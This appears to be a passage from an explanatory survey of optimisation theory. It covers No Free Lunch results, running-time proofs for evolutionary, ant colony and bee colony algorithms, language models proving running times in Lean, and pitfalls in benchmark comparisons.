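Needle-in-a-haystack problems form such a set, because redistributing the scores only moves the needle. Every non-repeating search therefore needs the same number of evaluations on average, about half of 2^n. The set of functions that count how many bits match a hidden string is not closed. If the best and worst strings exchange scores and nothing else changes, the result no longer counts matches with any string. The (1+1) EA's bound of 1,410 evaluations holds for every function in this set.

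The main objection to applying the theorem in practice is that real problems do not form a closed set. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, prove that closed sets are a negligible fraction of all possible sets of functions. With three candidates and two scores, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed, and with four candidates only 31 of 65,535 are.

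This count is weak evidence on its own, because nobody picks practical problems by drawing a set of functions at random. Igel and Toussaint also make a better argument, that practical problems have structure. In a route problem such as Olson's, if reversing one stretch of the loop saves ten miles and reversing a separate stretch saves five, reversing both saves fifteen. Redistributing the lengths among the loops would destroy this pattern, so the set of all route problems is not closed under such redistribution.

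*Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) points out that real searches also break the rule against repeated evaluations. The (1+1) EA flips no bits in more than a third of its steps, so it scores the same string again. These repeats do not help it, and on needle problems random guessing with repeats takes about twice as long as a search that avoids them.

McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, also rejects the common reading that an algorithm must be specialised to a domain to do well. One method could work in many domains if they share a useful regularity, such as similar candidates having similar scores.

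McDermott concludes that researchers can often ignore the theorem, and this seems right for the equal-averages result. But evolutionary search may still do badly on a set of problems that is not closed under permutation. For example, the set of trap functions with a hidden optimum is not closed, and the (1+1) EA is far slower on these functions than blind guessing. Anyone who claims that one method is better than another therefore still has to specify the problems. Success on one collection of problems is a reason to expect success on another only if both have the structure that the method exploits.

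### From artificial functions to real problems

OneMax and Jump are artificial. Lehre and Oliveto explain that theorists design such functions to isolate one feature, such as a gap, and that techniques developed on them have later worked for classical optimisation problems. Doerr and Neumann acknowledge that proofs usually cover more restricted settings than experiments do, but add that a proof shows why an algorithm behaves as it does. For example, the crossover proofs for Jump give a specific reason to keep the parents different.

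Theory is much less useful for predicting how long a real run will take. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Running-time Analysis of (μ+λ) Evolutionary Combinatorial Optimization Based on Multiple-gain Estimation*, say that running-time results for algorithms that use populations remain scarce on practical kinds of problem. One of their bounds is for travelling salesman problems in which every city lies on the outer boundary of the map, so the shortest tour follows that boundary.

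Doerr and Neumann report a bound for the (1+1) EA on a flat map with straight-line distances, where k of the n cities lie inside the boundary. The bound contains the term n^(4k) × (2k − 1)!, which is about 2 × 10^14 for 50 cities with only two inside. Most of Olson's landmarks were inland. Nobody could have predicted from a bound of this kind how quickly his genetic algorithm came close to the optimum.

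Even on OneMax, a bound can be far from the actual time. Lehre and Oliveto give a bound for an algorithm without elitism, in which the best few offspring replace all the parents. For 100 bits, with 160 offspring of which 16 survive, their formula gives more than two billion evaluations. The formula shows how the time grows with n but doesn't predict the actual time, and its constants are large because they come from a theorem general enough to cover many algorithms.

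Some work combines a proof with tests on real data. The SIGEVO abstracts describe a genetic algorithm that groups similar items by deleting links from a network. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the network as long as the number of deletions is small, and the researchers also tested it on protein interaction data. Another abstract in the collection argues that the field's usual test problems for searches with several goals are too symmetrical to represent realistic ones.

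Constants also matter in a recent result about genetic programming. *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming on Max* (Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris, 2026) studies a problem in which the search must build the program with the largest possible output from addition, multiplication and one constant, within a fixed depth. Ordinary genetic programming represents a program as a tree, where each intermediate result is used only once, while Cartesian genetic programming represents it as a graph, where later steps can reuse a result. Starting from 2, a graph can reach 256 in three operations: 2 + 2 = 4, 4 × 4 = 16 and 16 × 16 = 256. A tree needs seven operations and eight copies of the constant, because it has to build both halves of each calculation separately.

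If the best tree has n nodes, tree-based search takes at least order n log n evaluations. Dang and colleagues prove that a simple Cartesian search takes at most order (log n)^9, which is exponentially faster. Ignoring constants, however, (log n)^9 drops below n log n only when the tree has hundreds of billions of nodes. They also ran experiments on Max, but the proof guarantees an advantage only for enormous programs. The proof covers a single benchmark problem, though the reason for the speed-up, reusing intermediate results, could apply to many others.

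### Language models that prove running times

Lehre tested whether language models can design a search algorithm and also prove how long the algorithm takes. The proofs are in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Unlike AlphaEvolve, Lehre's system never compares its algorithms by experiment.

The model starts with a formal definition of the problem and random search, which takes up to order 2^n evaluations. It proposes a new algorithm in English and then writes it in Lean. It must prove, among other things, that the algorithm can reach every candidate, responds to scores and is not just random search. It then defines a potential, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the distance from the goal and is zero only at an optimum. If it can prove that the potential drops by at least ε with probability at least p at every step before the optimum, and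 that increases are rare and small enough, the expected running time is at most 4/(εp).

This formula is easier to use than adding up the waits, but less precise, because it uses a single p, set by the slowest step, for every step. On OneMax, the potential can be the fraction of bits that are wrong. Then ε is 1/n and p is 1/(en), the chance of correcting the last wrong bit. For 100 bits, the bound is about 109,000 evaluations, compared with 1,410 from adding up the waits. The model's own proof gave an even weaker bound, of order n^3.

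Lehre made 15 runs of the full system with frontier models on eight kinds of problem, and 12 produced a complete proof. For LeadingOnes, the model designed a version of the (1+1) EA that changes its mutation rate with the score, almost exactly as the best known rule does. The model's first proof gave a bound of 4.2 million evaluations for a 100-bit string. After Lehre supplied one extra inequality, the model proved a bound of about 112,000. Mathematicians already knew that the true figure is close to 6,800 for long strings, so the algorithm is much faster than the proof guarantees.

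The most impressive result was on a problem that Lehre invented so that the model could not have seen a solution. The points form a ring in a hidden order, and the search must choose as many as possible without choosing two neighbours. Lehre proves that the (1+1) EA needs exponential time, because the scores lead it towards choosing every point. The model's algorithm instead submits points two at a time and uses each score to tell whether the two are neighbours. It follows the neighbours round the ring, then chooses every second point. This takes order n^2 evaluations, but the algorithm is not evolutionary search, and its guarantee comes from exploiting the structure of one kind of problem.

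The structure of the system also mattered. When Lehre asked for an algorithm and proof in a single stage on the ring problem, the model returned random search. None of the open-weight models he tried completed the full process. Runs were too expensive to repeat often enough for a statistical analysis, so 12 out of 15 is not a reliable estimate of the success rate.

Three of the 12 complete proofs are also less useful than they sound. One is for an algorithm that improves on random search only by a constant factor. The other two are for versions of vertex cover in which the score shows only the size of a selection and whether it covers the network. These algorithms use evaluations to find out where the links are, work out the best cover without further evaluations, and then submit it. Lean confirmed a bound of order n^3 evaluations for general networks, but the bound does not count the computation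 between evaluations, and nobody knows a fast exact method for vertex cover.

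## Ant colony search and getting stuck on an early path

Ant colony optimisation builds each candidate from scratch, one piece at a time, rather than altering finished candidates as mutation and crossover do. It carries experience forward in a table of pheromone values, one number for each possible piece. On a route, a piece is a leg between two cities, and a high pheromone value makes the simulated ants more likely to use that leg. In nature, ants on a shorter path complete it sooner, so their chemical trail builds up faster and attracts more ants. In the algorithm, this feedback concentrates the search on good routes, but it can also keep the search on whichever route it found first.

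### How an ant builds a route

Stützle and Hoos (2000), in *MAX–MIN Ant System*, describe how the original Ant System plans a tour. Each ant starts in a random city and keeps moving to cities it has not yet visited. From its current city, it moves to a particular next city with probability

(pheromone on the leg)^α × (desirability of the leg)^β ÷ (the sum of this product over all unvisited cities).

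Desirability is 1 divided by the leg's length, so nearer cities are more desirable. The user sets α and β to control how much pheromone and distance count. Suppose three cities remain, at distances of 10, 20 and 40 miles, and the legs to them have pheromone values of 1, 2 and 4. If α and β are both 1, the differences in distance and pheromone cancel out and each city has a one-in-three chance. Raising β to 2 changes the probabilities to 57, 29 and 14 per cent.

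Each ant keeps a list of the cities it has visited, so every finished tour is valid. Crossover on lists of cities can produce invalid tours. The desirability term gives the ants information about individual legs that is not in the score of a whole tour, so an ant colony is strictly a black-box search only if β is zero.

When all the ants have finished, a share ρ of the pheromone on every leg evaporates. (Stützle and Hoos write ρ for the share that remains.) Each ant then adds 1/L to the pheromone on every leg it used, where L is the length of its tour. Legs that belong to short tours, or to many tours, therefore gain the most. Pheromone on an unused leg shrinks exponentially, which Stützle and Hoos describe as a way for the algorithm to forget bad choices.

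### Two branches

The same mechanism can make the algorithm miss a good choice. Suppose only two branches lead to the food, a short one of length 1 and a long one of length 2. Both start with pheromone 1. Ants go one at a time, and each chooses a branch with probability proportional to its pheromone alone. After each trip, half the pheromone on each branch evaporates, and the ant adds 1/length to the branch it took.

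An ant that takes the long branch adds 1/2 to the pheromone there, exactly replacing what evaporated. The short branch gets no new pheromone and loses half of what it has each time.

| Ants so far, all on the long branch | Pheromone on short branch | Pheromone on long branch | Chance that the next ant takes the long branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 4/5 |
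| 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 8/9 |

The chance that the first four ants all take the long branch is the product of the last column, about 0.24. The later factors are so close to 1 that the product never falls below about 0.21, however many ants follow. A colony that sends one ant at a time therefore has about a 21 per cent chance of never trying the short branch. Remembering the best solution was enough to make a genetic algorithm converge, but it does not help here because the colony may never find the short branch.

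Information about distance makes this less likely. With α and β both 1, the chances of taking the long branch become 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and so on, and the probability that every ant takes it tends to 7 per cent. Sending more ants at once also helps. If ten ants choose before each update, and only one of them deposits pheromone, the probability that no ant ever takes the short branch is 0.21^10, or about one in six million. Neither change makes the probability zero.

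Evaporation causes the failure. If only a tenth of the pheromone evaporates after each ant, the chance of never trying the short branch falls from 21 to about 2.6 per cent. With no evaporation, the chance that the first k ants all take the long branch is 6/((k + 2)(k + 3)), which is 0.06 per cent for 100 ants and tends to zero as k grows. Evaporation removes pheromone from the short branch even when no ant has tested it, so the algorithm can drop that branch without any information about it.

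On larger problems, the extreme outcome is stagnation, in which all the ants keep building the same solution. Stützle and Hoos discuss a version of Ant System that gives extra pheromone to the best tour found so far. With a moderate amount of this reinforcement, the ants seemed to find better tours sooner, but too much made the search settle early on poor ones.

### Setting a lower limit

In Stützle and Hoos's Max-Min Ant System, only one ant, which has one of the best solutions, deposits pheromone after each round. This reinforces good solutions more strongly than Ant System does, but it also raises the risk of stagnation. To counter that risk, the algorithm keeps every pheromone value between a minimum and a maximum.

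In the two-branch example, suppose that pheromone can't fall below 0.1. The long branch still has pheromone 1, so every ant has at least a 0.1/1.1, or 1 in 11, chance of taking the short branch. On average, the colony tries the short branch after at most 11 ants, and the chance that 50 ants in a row all miss it is below 1 per cent. The chance that every ant misses it tends to zero as the number of ants grows. Like mutation in Rudolph's proof, the minimum keeps every candidate possible at every step.

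It also means that the ants never settle completely on one path, even though the colony's record of the best path converges. Once the short branch is the best known and receives all the deposits, its pheromone rises towards 2 while the long branch stays at 0.1. About one ant in 21 still takes the long branch.

The guarantee is much weaker for longer routes. If a route involves 20 such choices, the minimum guarantees only a (1/11)^20 chance that an ant gets them all right, so the average wait could be as long as about 7 × 10^20 ants. Tossing a coin at each choice would take about a million attempts on average.

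The practical case for the Max-Min Ant System depends on whether good solutions help the ants find better ones. Stützle and Hoos cite studies of travelling salesman problems in which shorter tours tend to share more legs with the optimal tour, so adding pheromone to the legs of a good tour also makes the ants more likely to choose optimal legs. They warn that ant colony algorithms may do poorly on problems without this pattern. Their program also improves the ants' tours by local search, such as replacing up to three legs at a time, so its results do not come from pheromone alone.

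### What Gutjahr's proofs assume

Walter Gutjahr published the first convergence proofs for ant colony optimisation. His first result, from 2000, concerned a colony with a constant evaporation rate and no lower limit on pheromone (Manthey, van Rhijn and colleagues, 2025, *Convergence and Running Time of Time-dependent Ant Colony Algorithms*). Such a colony finds the optimum with probability 1 − ε, where ε depends on the number of ants, the evaporation rate and the size of the optimal solution. Running the algorithm for longer does not reduce ε. The 21 per cent in the two-branch example is a failure probability of this kind.

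In *ACO algorithms with guaranteed convergence to the optimal solution*, Gutjahr (2002) removed ε by letting one setting change during the run. One version lowers the evaporation rate. The other keeps evaporation constant but slowly lowers the minimum pheromone value towards zero. Both find an optimum with probability one and eventually leave pheromone only on the pieces of an optimal solution, so the ants themselves settle on it. Rudolph's memory slot does not make the population settle in this way.

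In both versions, the change must be slow enough. Until an ant finds an optimal route of L legs, evaporation reduces the pheromone on each leg, and the chance that an ant follows the whole route shrinks as the Lth power of the pheromone remaining on a leg. The colony is certain to find the route if the sum of these chances over all rounds is infinite. With constant evaporation, the chances shrink geometrically, so their sum is finite.

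Gutjahr's proof requires the evaporation rate in round m to fall roughly as 1/(m log m). Manthey and colleagues show that a rate of α/m is enough, where α is now a constant smaller than 1/(2L). For a tour of 50 cities, α must be below 0.01, so less than 1 per cent of the pheromone evaporates in the first round and less than 0.01 per cent in the hundredth. After a million rounds, a leg that no ant has reinforced still has about 87 per cent of its original pheromone. So the ants still choose almost as randomly as they did at the start, which is largely why the guarantee holds.

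Manthey and colleagues also derive a limit on the number of rounds needed that grows at least as fast as n^(2L) divided by the number of ants, where n is the number of points in the network. For 50 cities, n^(2L) is about 10^170, while randomly shuffling Olson's 50 landmarks takes about 3 × 10^62 attempts. Manthey and colleagues expect much better bounds are possible for specific problems.

In the version with a falling minimum, the minimum pheromone level in round m is a constant divided by log(m + 1), so it halves between the thousandth round and the millionth. The chance of following an optimal route falls no faster than a power of 1/log m, which is slow enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite. Evaporation can stay constant, so the colony can still learn quickly from good solutions.

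### Counting ones and the evaporation rate

*Simple Max-Min Ant Systems and the Optimization of Linear Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (Kötzing, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) studies how evaporation affects the running time of the ant colony counterpart of the (1+1) EA. A single ant builds a string of n bits by choosing 0 or 1 at each position. The two options at a position have pheromone values that add up to 1, so each value is the probability of choosing that option. All values start at 1/2 and stay between 1/n and 1 − 1/n. After each new string, the algorithm reinforces the best string found so far.

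If the best string does not change for (ln n)/ρ steps, every pheromone value reaches its limit. Each new bit then differs from the best string with probability 1/n, as in the (1+1) EA. For 100 bits, the pheromone values take about 46 steps to reach their limits if ρ is 0.1 and about 460 if ρ is 0.01. If ρ is 1, they reach their limits immediately, and the ant algorithm is the same as the (1+1) EA.

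Kötzing and colleagues prove that the expected time to maximise the number of ones is at most of order

n log n + n/ρ.

The first term is the time the (1+1) EA needs. The second arises because the pheromone takes on the order of 1/ρ steps to adjust to a better string, and the search may need up to n improvements. For 100 bits, ignoring constant factors, the first term is about 460. The second is 200 if ρ is 0.5, 1,000 if it is 0.1 and 10,000 if it is 0.01, so slow evaporation weakens the guarantee.

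The bound is lowest when ρ is 1, but in experiments somewhat slower evaporation made the search faster. Kötzing and colleagues ran the algorithm 1,000 times per setting on strings of 200 to 1,000 bits, and it was up to about 30 per cent faster with ρ at 0.1 than at 1. In further tests on 100 bits, they lowered ρ to about 0.001. At such low values the running time grew almost in proportion to 1/ρ, which is consistent with the bound.

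The bound also covers only one problem. For functions in which each bit can have a different positive weight, the best bound Kötzing and colleagues prove is of order (n^3 log n)/ρ, which improves on earlier bounds that were exponential in the worst case. They conjecture that n log n + n/ρ holds for all such functions.

### A shortest path that ants rarely find

Manthey and colleagues report that Nattapat Attiratanasunthron and Jittat Fakcharoenphol constructed a network on which the Max-Min Ant System needs exponential time to find a shortest path if all the ants start from the same point. Finding a shortest path seems an ideal problem for simulated ants, and standard methods such as the Bellman–Ford algorithm solve it quickly.

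A network from Manthey and colleagues' proofs helps to explain how this can happen. A chain of 30 points leads to a target, and at each point an ant can move one step along the chain or take an exit to a junction. Every step has length 1, except the road from the junction to the target, which has length 99. Staying on the chain gives a path of length 30. Leaving at once gives a path of length 100, and leaving after five correct steps gives 105. Each correct choice therefore worsens an ant's score unless the ant makes all of them, much as each correct bit did in the trap function.

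If all the ants start at the far end, the colony soon reinforces the first exit. The other 29 points then have equal pheromone on both options, so an ant that passes the first exit has a 1/2^29 chance, or about one in 540 million, of staying on the chain to the end.

Attiratanasunthron and Fakcharoenphol solved this by putting an ant on every point and letting each ant update only the pheromone on the roads leaving its starting point. In the example, the ant next to the target has only one decision to make and quickly finds the right road. Once the pheromone there favours this road, the ant one step further back has only its own choice to learn, so correct choices spread backwards along the chain. For networks without cycles, with n points and m roads, they proved a bound of order (n^2 × m × log n)/ρ rounds. Dirk Sudholt and Christian Thyssen later extended the method to more general networks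 and improved the bound.

This works because every part of a shortest path is itself a shortest path between its endpoints, so the colony can solve the problem in stages. A travelling salesman problem cannot be divided this way, because the best way to finish a tour depends on which cities the ant has already visited.

### Gutjahr's two methods on shortest paths

Gutjahr left open how long his time-dependent algorithms take on specific problems. Manthey and colleagues applied both of his changes to the version with an ant on every point. They proved that lowering the evaporation rate can make the search extremely slow, while lowering the minimum pheromone value does not.

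The first result covers evaporation rates of the form α/m^β, where α is below 1 and β is any positive constant. On chains like the one above, the number of rounds the colony needs grows at least exponentially with the square root of the chain's length. About half the ants take the wrong exit in the first round. They then keep reinforcing it until they find the complete shortest path, because every path that leaves the chain later is longer.

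When β is 1 and an ant first finds its shortest path in round m, the pheromone on its wrong exit takes a further number of rounds proportional to m to fade. Ants further back have to wait for it to fade, and by then evaporation is even slower. The proof divides a chain of n points into about √n stretches and shows that each stretch multiplies the time so far by at least a constant factor. If that factor were 2, a chain of 10,000 points would have 100 stretches and take around 2^100, or 10^30, rounds.

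Other values of β also lead to long delays. If β is greater than 1, evaporation slows so quickly that the wrong exits always keep a fixed share of their pheromone, so an ant faces a substantial risk of error at every point. If β is less than 1, the correct road can lose so much pheromone while the ants ahead are still learning their part that an ant then takes a very long time to try it.

With a falling minimum, constant evaporation and the settings Manthey and colleagues recommend as an example, the expected time is polynomial, at most of order n^4 log n + (n log n)/ρ rounds. The probability that any ant takes a path that is not shortest also tends to zero. The bound is somewhat worse than the one for a fixed minimum, but they think this is mostly due to the analysis. The minimum falls only by a factor of order log n over any polynomial number of rounds, so the actual difference should be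 small.

These results favour lowering the minimum pheromone level over time rather than the evaporation rate, at least for shortest paths. But people use ant colonies mainly for problems that have no known fast exact method, and Manthey and colleagues don't establish how long either variant takes on those.

### When the lengths change or the measurements are noisy

A search that has settled on the shortest path may have to start learning again if a road closes. *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (Roostapour, Pourhassan and Neumann, 2018) surveys proofs about such changes. After a single change, the time the Max-Min Ant System takes to find the new shortest paths depends on both the minimum pheromone value and the evaporation rate. A higher minimum makes ants try little-used roads sooner, and faster evaporation makes old trails fade sooner.

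Repeated changes can be harder. A colony with a few ants per starting point can keep up with certain small, regular changes. But on some networks that alternate between two sets of lengths, it would need exponentially many ants to have a reasonable chance of finding an optimal solution in every round.

Slow evaporation can help in such cases. Roostapour and colleagues describe an artificial bit-string problem called Maze, with oscillating scores. The Max-Min Ant System follows the moving optimum if the evaporation rate ρ is of order 1/n, while the (1+1) EA almost certainly loses track of it.

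Noise in the measured path lengths can mislead a colony that keeps its best path so far. For one type of random delay, the colony may need exponential time to find even a good approximation. A version that remeasures the stored path at each comparison with a new path finds shortest paths easily despite the noise.

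## Bee colony search and what benchmark results prove

Theorists have proved running times for ant colony algorithms on several kinds of problem. Similar proofs for bee colony algorithms are scarce, so the evidence for them comes mainly from experiments. Karaboga designed the artificial bee colony algorithm for problems in which a candidate solution is a list of numbers, such as the measurements of a machine part, rather than a route or a bit string.

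### Employed bees, onlookers and scouts

In *A powerful and efficient algorithm for numerical function optimization*, Karaboga and Basturk (2007) call each stored candidate a food source. The colony has one employed bee for each source and an equal number of onlookers. In every cycle, each employed bee tries one change to its own source. Each onlooker then picks a source by proportional selection and tries one change to it, so better sources tend to get more attempts.

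To change source i, a bee picks one of its numbers, j, and another source, k, both at random. The new value is

x_ij + φ × (x_ij − x_kj),

where φ is a random number between −1 and 1. The other numbers stay the same, and the bee keeps the new candidate if it scores at least as well as the old one.

Suppose the aim is to minimise the sum of the squares of two numbers. A bee at (3, 4), which scores 25, picks the first number and compares it with that of a source at (1, −2). If φ is −0.5, the new value is 3 − 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 2. The candidate (2, 4) scores 20, so it replaces (3, 4). If φ is 0.5, the new value is 4, the score rises to 32 and the bee discards the change. The new value can fall anywhere between 1 and 5, and the half of that range below 3 improves the score.

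The step length depends on the gap between the two sources. If the other source were at (2.9, −2), the new value would lie between 2.9 and 3.1. Karaboga and Basturk point out that the steps therefore shrink automatically as the colony approaches the optimum. But the steps shrink in the same way around a local optimum. If every source has 4 as its second number, employed bees and onlookers can never change that number, just as crossover could not restore a lost bit.

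In bee colony search, an employed bee whose source goes too long without improvement becomes a scout and replaces the source with a random candidate. The user sets this waiting time, called the limit. A common formula multiplies the number of employed bees by the number of variables, so 25 employed bees and 30 variables give a limit of 750. In Karaboga and Basturk's version, at most one bee becomes a scout in each cycle. The colony can abandon even its best source, so the program has to save a copy of the best candidate separately.

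### What the scouts guarantee

Each scout draws its candidate from the whole search space, so if the colony never stops sending scouts, one will eventually land within any chosen distance of the optimum. Random sampling also guarantees this eventual convergence.

For example, suppose there are 30 variables, each between −15 and 15, and a candidate is good enough if every variable is within 0.5 of its best value. A scout has a 1 in 30 chance of getting any one variable right and a (1/30)^30 chance of getting them all right, so the average wait is about 2 × 10^44 scouts. With two variables, it would be 900. In Karaboga and Basturk's experiments, a colony of 125 bees made about 125 ordinary evaluations for each scout it could send. Random sampling would have made more than 100 random draws in the same number of evaluations, so it would provide this guarantee sooner.

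The abandonment rule does not guarantee continued scouting. As the sources converge on a local optimum, the distances between them shrink, and so do their steps. Tiny improvements can then continue, and each one resets that source's count towards the limit.

Employed bees and onlookers may find the optimum much sooner than scouts would. Karaboga and Basturk tested this on the Schwefel function, which has many valleys and a second-best minimum far from the best one, where the score is 0. With 30 variables, the bee colony's average score over 30 runs was 147 after 1,000 cycles, compared with 13.5 for a genetic algorithm. After 2,000 cycles the bee colony's average was 0.0004, and that remainder comes from rounding a constant in the function's formula. They wrote that this "proves" that the algorithm can escape a local minimum and find the global one.

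The experiment shows that the algorithm found the optimum of this function, apparently in all 30 runs, since the final scores hardly differed. If one run in ten failed, 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4 per cent of the time, so the success rate with these settings is probably high. But the experiment gives no success rate for other functions, and it cannot show that the scouts made the difference because it did not test a version without them. Karaboga and Basturk also do not report how the genetic algorithm would have done with the extra cycles.

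### Thirty runs that fell short

Taw, Gurrapadi and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the Social Interactions in the Artificial Bee Colony Algorithm*, tested the algorithm on the Rastrigin function, which has a regular pattern of local optima, with 100 and with 1,000 variables. Karaboga and Basturk had reported an average score of zero, the optimum, on the 30-variable version. None of Taw and colleagues' 30 runs reached the optimum in a million evaluations. Some runs stopped improving before cycle 3,000 of roughly 9,950, while others improved for longer.

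To study how the bees affect one another, Taw and colleagues recorded a link between two bees whenever one made a successful move using the other's position. Successful moves became rarer after about ten cycles. Over periods shorter than ten cycles, the links joined the bees into separate groups rather than one colony. Taw and colleagues conclude that the bees lack continuous coordination and note that scouts have no memory of where the colony has already searched.

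The links show when the bees stopped helping one another, but not that this caused the stagnation. Part of the reason may simply be that the bees tried so few changes to each variable. Each cycle took about 100 evaluations, which suggests 50 sources with two attempts each, or about 20,000 attempts per source over the whole run. Each attempt changes only one of the 1,000 variables, so each variable in a source gets about 20 attempts. Taw and colleagues also acknowledge that one test function cannot show how the colony behaves in general.

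### Reliability across runs

Researchers can measure how reliably a program solves a particular problem by running it many times with different random seeds, the starting values that determine its random choices. The success rate is the share of runs that reach a stated target within a stated number of evaluations. The spread of the final scores shows how much a result depends on luck. Any figure for the number of evaluations needed to reach the target should include those used in failed runs.

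Reporting only the best run can hide all of this. The invented example below compares two methods, and each method is run ten times for up to 100,000 evaluations per run. Lower scores are better, and the target is 1.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| Median score | 48.5 | 0.8 |
| Runs that reached the target | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average evaluations in a successful run | 20,000 | 60,000 |
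| Total evaluations per success, including failed runs | 920,000 | 85,000 |

Method A takes almost 11 times as much computation per success as the other method, although its best run is more accurate and three times as fast. If method A's true success rate is 10 per cent, a researcher who ran it 30 times and published only the best result would have a 96 per cent chance of publishing a success.

Ten runs are also too few for precise estimates. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 44 to 97 per cent. More runs would narrow that range, but only for this problem and these settings. Since no method is best on every problem, a user also needs reason to think the test problems resemble the real ones.

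### Equal budgets and the choice of limit

A comparison is fair only if each method gets the same number of evaluations. In *On clarifying misconceptions when comparing variants of the Artificial Bee Colony Algorithm*, Mernik, Liu, Karaboga and colleagues (2015) warn against comparing methods by the number of cycles or generations. In the experiments above, Karaboga and Basturk's 125 bees used about 125 evaluations per cycle, but Taw and colleagues' 50 bees used about 100. Comparing 1,000 cycles of Taw and colleagues' colony with 1,000 generations of a genetic algorithm with 50 candidates would therefore give the bees about twice as many evaluations.

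In *Maximum number of generations as a stopping criterion considered harmful*, Ravber, Liu and colleagues (2022) object to generation counts as a stopping criterion for evolutionary algorithms in general. *How Does the Number of Objective Function Evaluations Impact Our Understanding* (2021) reports that comparing algorithms at equal numbers of evaluations was already standard practice.

Which method performs better can depend on the size of the budget, even when all methods get the same budget. Veček, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *On the Importance of the Artificial Bee Colony Control Parameter ‘Limit’*, compared the usual formula for the limit with nine fixed values on five functions, with 100 runs for each combination of settings. With 250,000 evaluations per run, the formula was almost always at least as good as the fixed values. With 100,000, other limits often did better. For 24 bees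 and ten variables, the formula gives a limit of 120, and on one function all six fixed limits from 250 to 1,500 were significantly better.

Veček and colleagues also measured the number of evaluations needed to reach a target score. At least one fixed limit beat the formula on this measure in almost every case, but the difference was seldom statistically significant. A researcher who tested only the larger budget would have concluded that the formula was a safe choice.

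Erciyes University advertises the algorithm as using only common control parameters, such as colony size and the number of cycles. But Veček and colleagues found that colony size made little difference, while performance was very sensitive to the limit, a parameter specific to this algorithm.

### Functions that suit a method

Benchmark results also depend on the choice of test functions. Three of the five functions that Karaboga and Basturk used have their optimum at zero, the centre of the range. A method that pulls candidates towards the centre will do well on such functions even if it ignores the scores. For example, halving every number at each step takes a value of 600 to less than a millionth in 30 steps. Kudela warned in 2022 that this tendency, called centre bias, makes some methods look strong. Moving the optimum away from the centre exposes the bias, because the halving method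 then fails, while an unbiased method should do about as well as before.

The bee colony's update formula has no such pull. The average change is zero wherever the source is, because φ is as likely to be positive as negative. Karaboga and Basturk also tested the colony on the Schwefel function, whose optimum has every number at about 421 in a range from −500 to 500, and the colony eventually found that optimum.

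The bee colony does benefit from another feature, separability. A function is separable if it is a sum of parts that each depend on one variable, so a change to one variable that improves the result does so whatever values the others have. This suits the bee colony, which changes one variable at a time. *Rastrigin* and *Schwefel* are both separable. *Black-box optimization benchmarking for noiseless function testbed using artificial bee colony algorithm* (2010) reports that, on a standard set of test functions called BBOB, the bee colony was highly successful on separable functions and on those with weak structure.

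The Rosenbrock function is not separable. With two variables, it is 100 × (x² − y)² + (1 − x)², and its minimum is at (1, 1). At (0.5, 0.25) the score is 0.25. Moving to (0.6, 0.36) lowers it to 0.16, but changing only x to 0.6 raises it to 1.37. Even changing only x to 0.51 makes the score slightly worse, so a bee has to move along the valley in very small steps.

With 30 variables, Karaboga and Basturk's colony averaged 0.22 on this function after 1,000 cycles, while the best of the three other methods averaged 98. But Veček and colleagues found that with five or more variables, no setting of the limit brought the score within a millionth of the optimum in a million evaluations. The bee colony can far outperform other methods on a benchmark and still not reach the optimum to the required accuracy.

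### New animals, familiar methods

Researchers have also based search methods on cuckoos, frogs, exploding grenades, classroom teaching and musical improvisation. Sörensen and other critics object that many of these are known methods renamed to fit a metaphor. Some add that the mathematics often has little to do with the metaphor, and that authors justify a new method by saying that nobody has used its metaphor before.

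*On the Performance of Metaheuristics* (Boveiri and Khayami, 2020) lists formulas for several methods, and these support the objection. In cuckoo optimisation, a candidate moves a random part of the way towards the best one. Particle swarm optimisation, a 1995 method that imitates flocks of birds, combines the candidate's previous step, a pull towards its own best earlier position and a pull towards the best position any candidate has found. Without the first two, the move is the same as in cuckoo optimisation. If a candidate is at 10, the best is at 4 and the random multiplier is 0.5, both formulas move the candidate to 7. Cuckoo optimisation also tests points around each candidate, a step described as laying eggs, but this is ordinary local search. Boveiri and Khayami call most newer methods slightly modified versions of basic ones.

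Much of the bee colony algorithm also appears in earlier methods. Onlookers choose sources by the same proportional selection that genetic algorithms use, and a scout restarts the search from a random point. Differential evolution, introduced in 1997, already changed candidates by adding scaled differences between other candidates. Karaboga combined these ideas in a new way, but the comparison with bees does not explain why the combination should work.

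Defenders can reply that a method may work well whatever people call it. Boveiri and Khayami ranked the bee colony first of five methods on 20 functions, with particle swarm second and cuckoo optimisation last. They gave each method 40,000 evaluations on 30 variables and considered this enough. However, they note that competitions often allow 10,000 per variable, which would be 300,000 here. A larger budget could change the order, as the experiments on the limit show.

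The defenders have better evidence from tests that switch off one part of the algorithm. Veček and colleagues tried various limits, including infinity, which removes the scouts, and zero, which sends them out as often as possible. On one function with up to ten variables, the algorithm almost always found the exact optimum within 250,000 evaluations, except at these two extremes. Scouts therefore helped on this function, as long as they were not sent out too often. This answers the charge that the bee colony is useless, but it does not show that its parts are new.

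Later work has made comparisons more careful but has not solved the problem. Liao, Aydin and Stützle (2013) found that researchers had often tested bee colony variants under different conditions and with different amounts of tuning. A variant can then win because its inventors tuned it more carefully than they tuned its rivals. Ravber, Šmid and colleagues (2025) reported that differences in problems, settings and stopping rules still make fair comparison difficult. Shared software can help, but they found that it is often unclear which version of an algorithm the software contains.

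### Comparing by tokens

When a language model writes the candidates, searches with equal numbers of evaluations can use unequal amounts of computation. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* analyses 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks, all using GPT-5 mini. Each evolved candidate took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because the prompt included earlier programs. An independent sample took between 4,000 and 6,000, because its prompt contained only the task. Evolution therefore used about six times as much computation as independent sampling for the same number of candidates.

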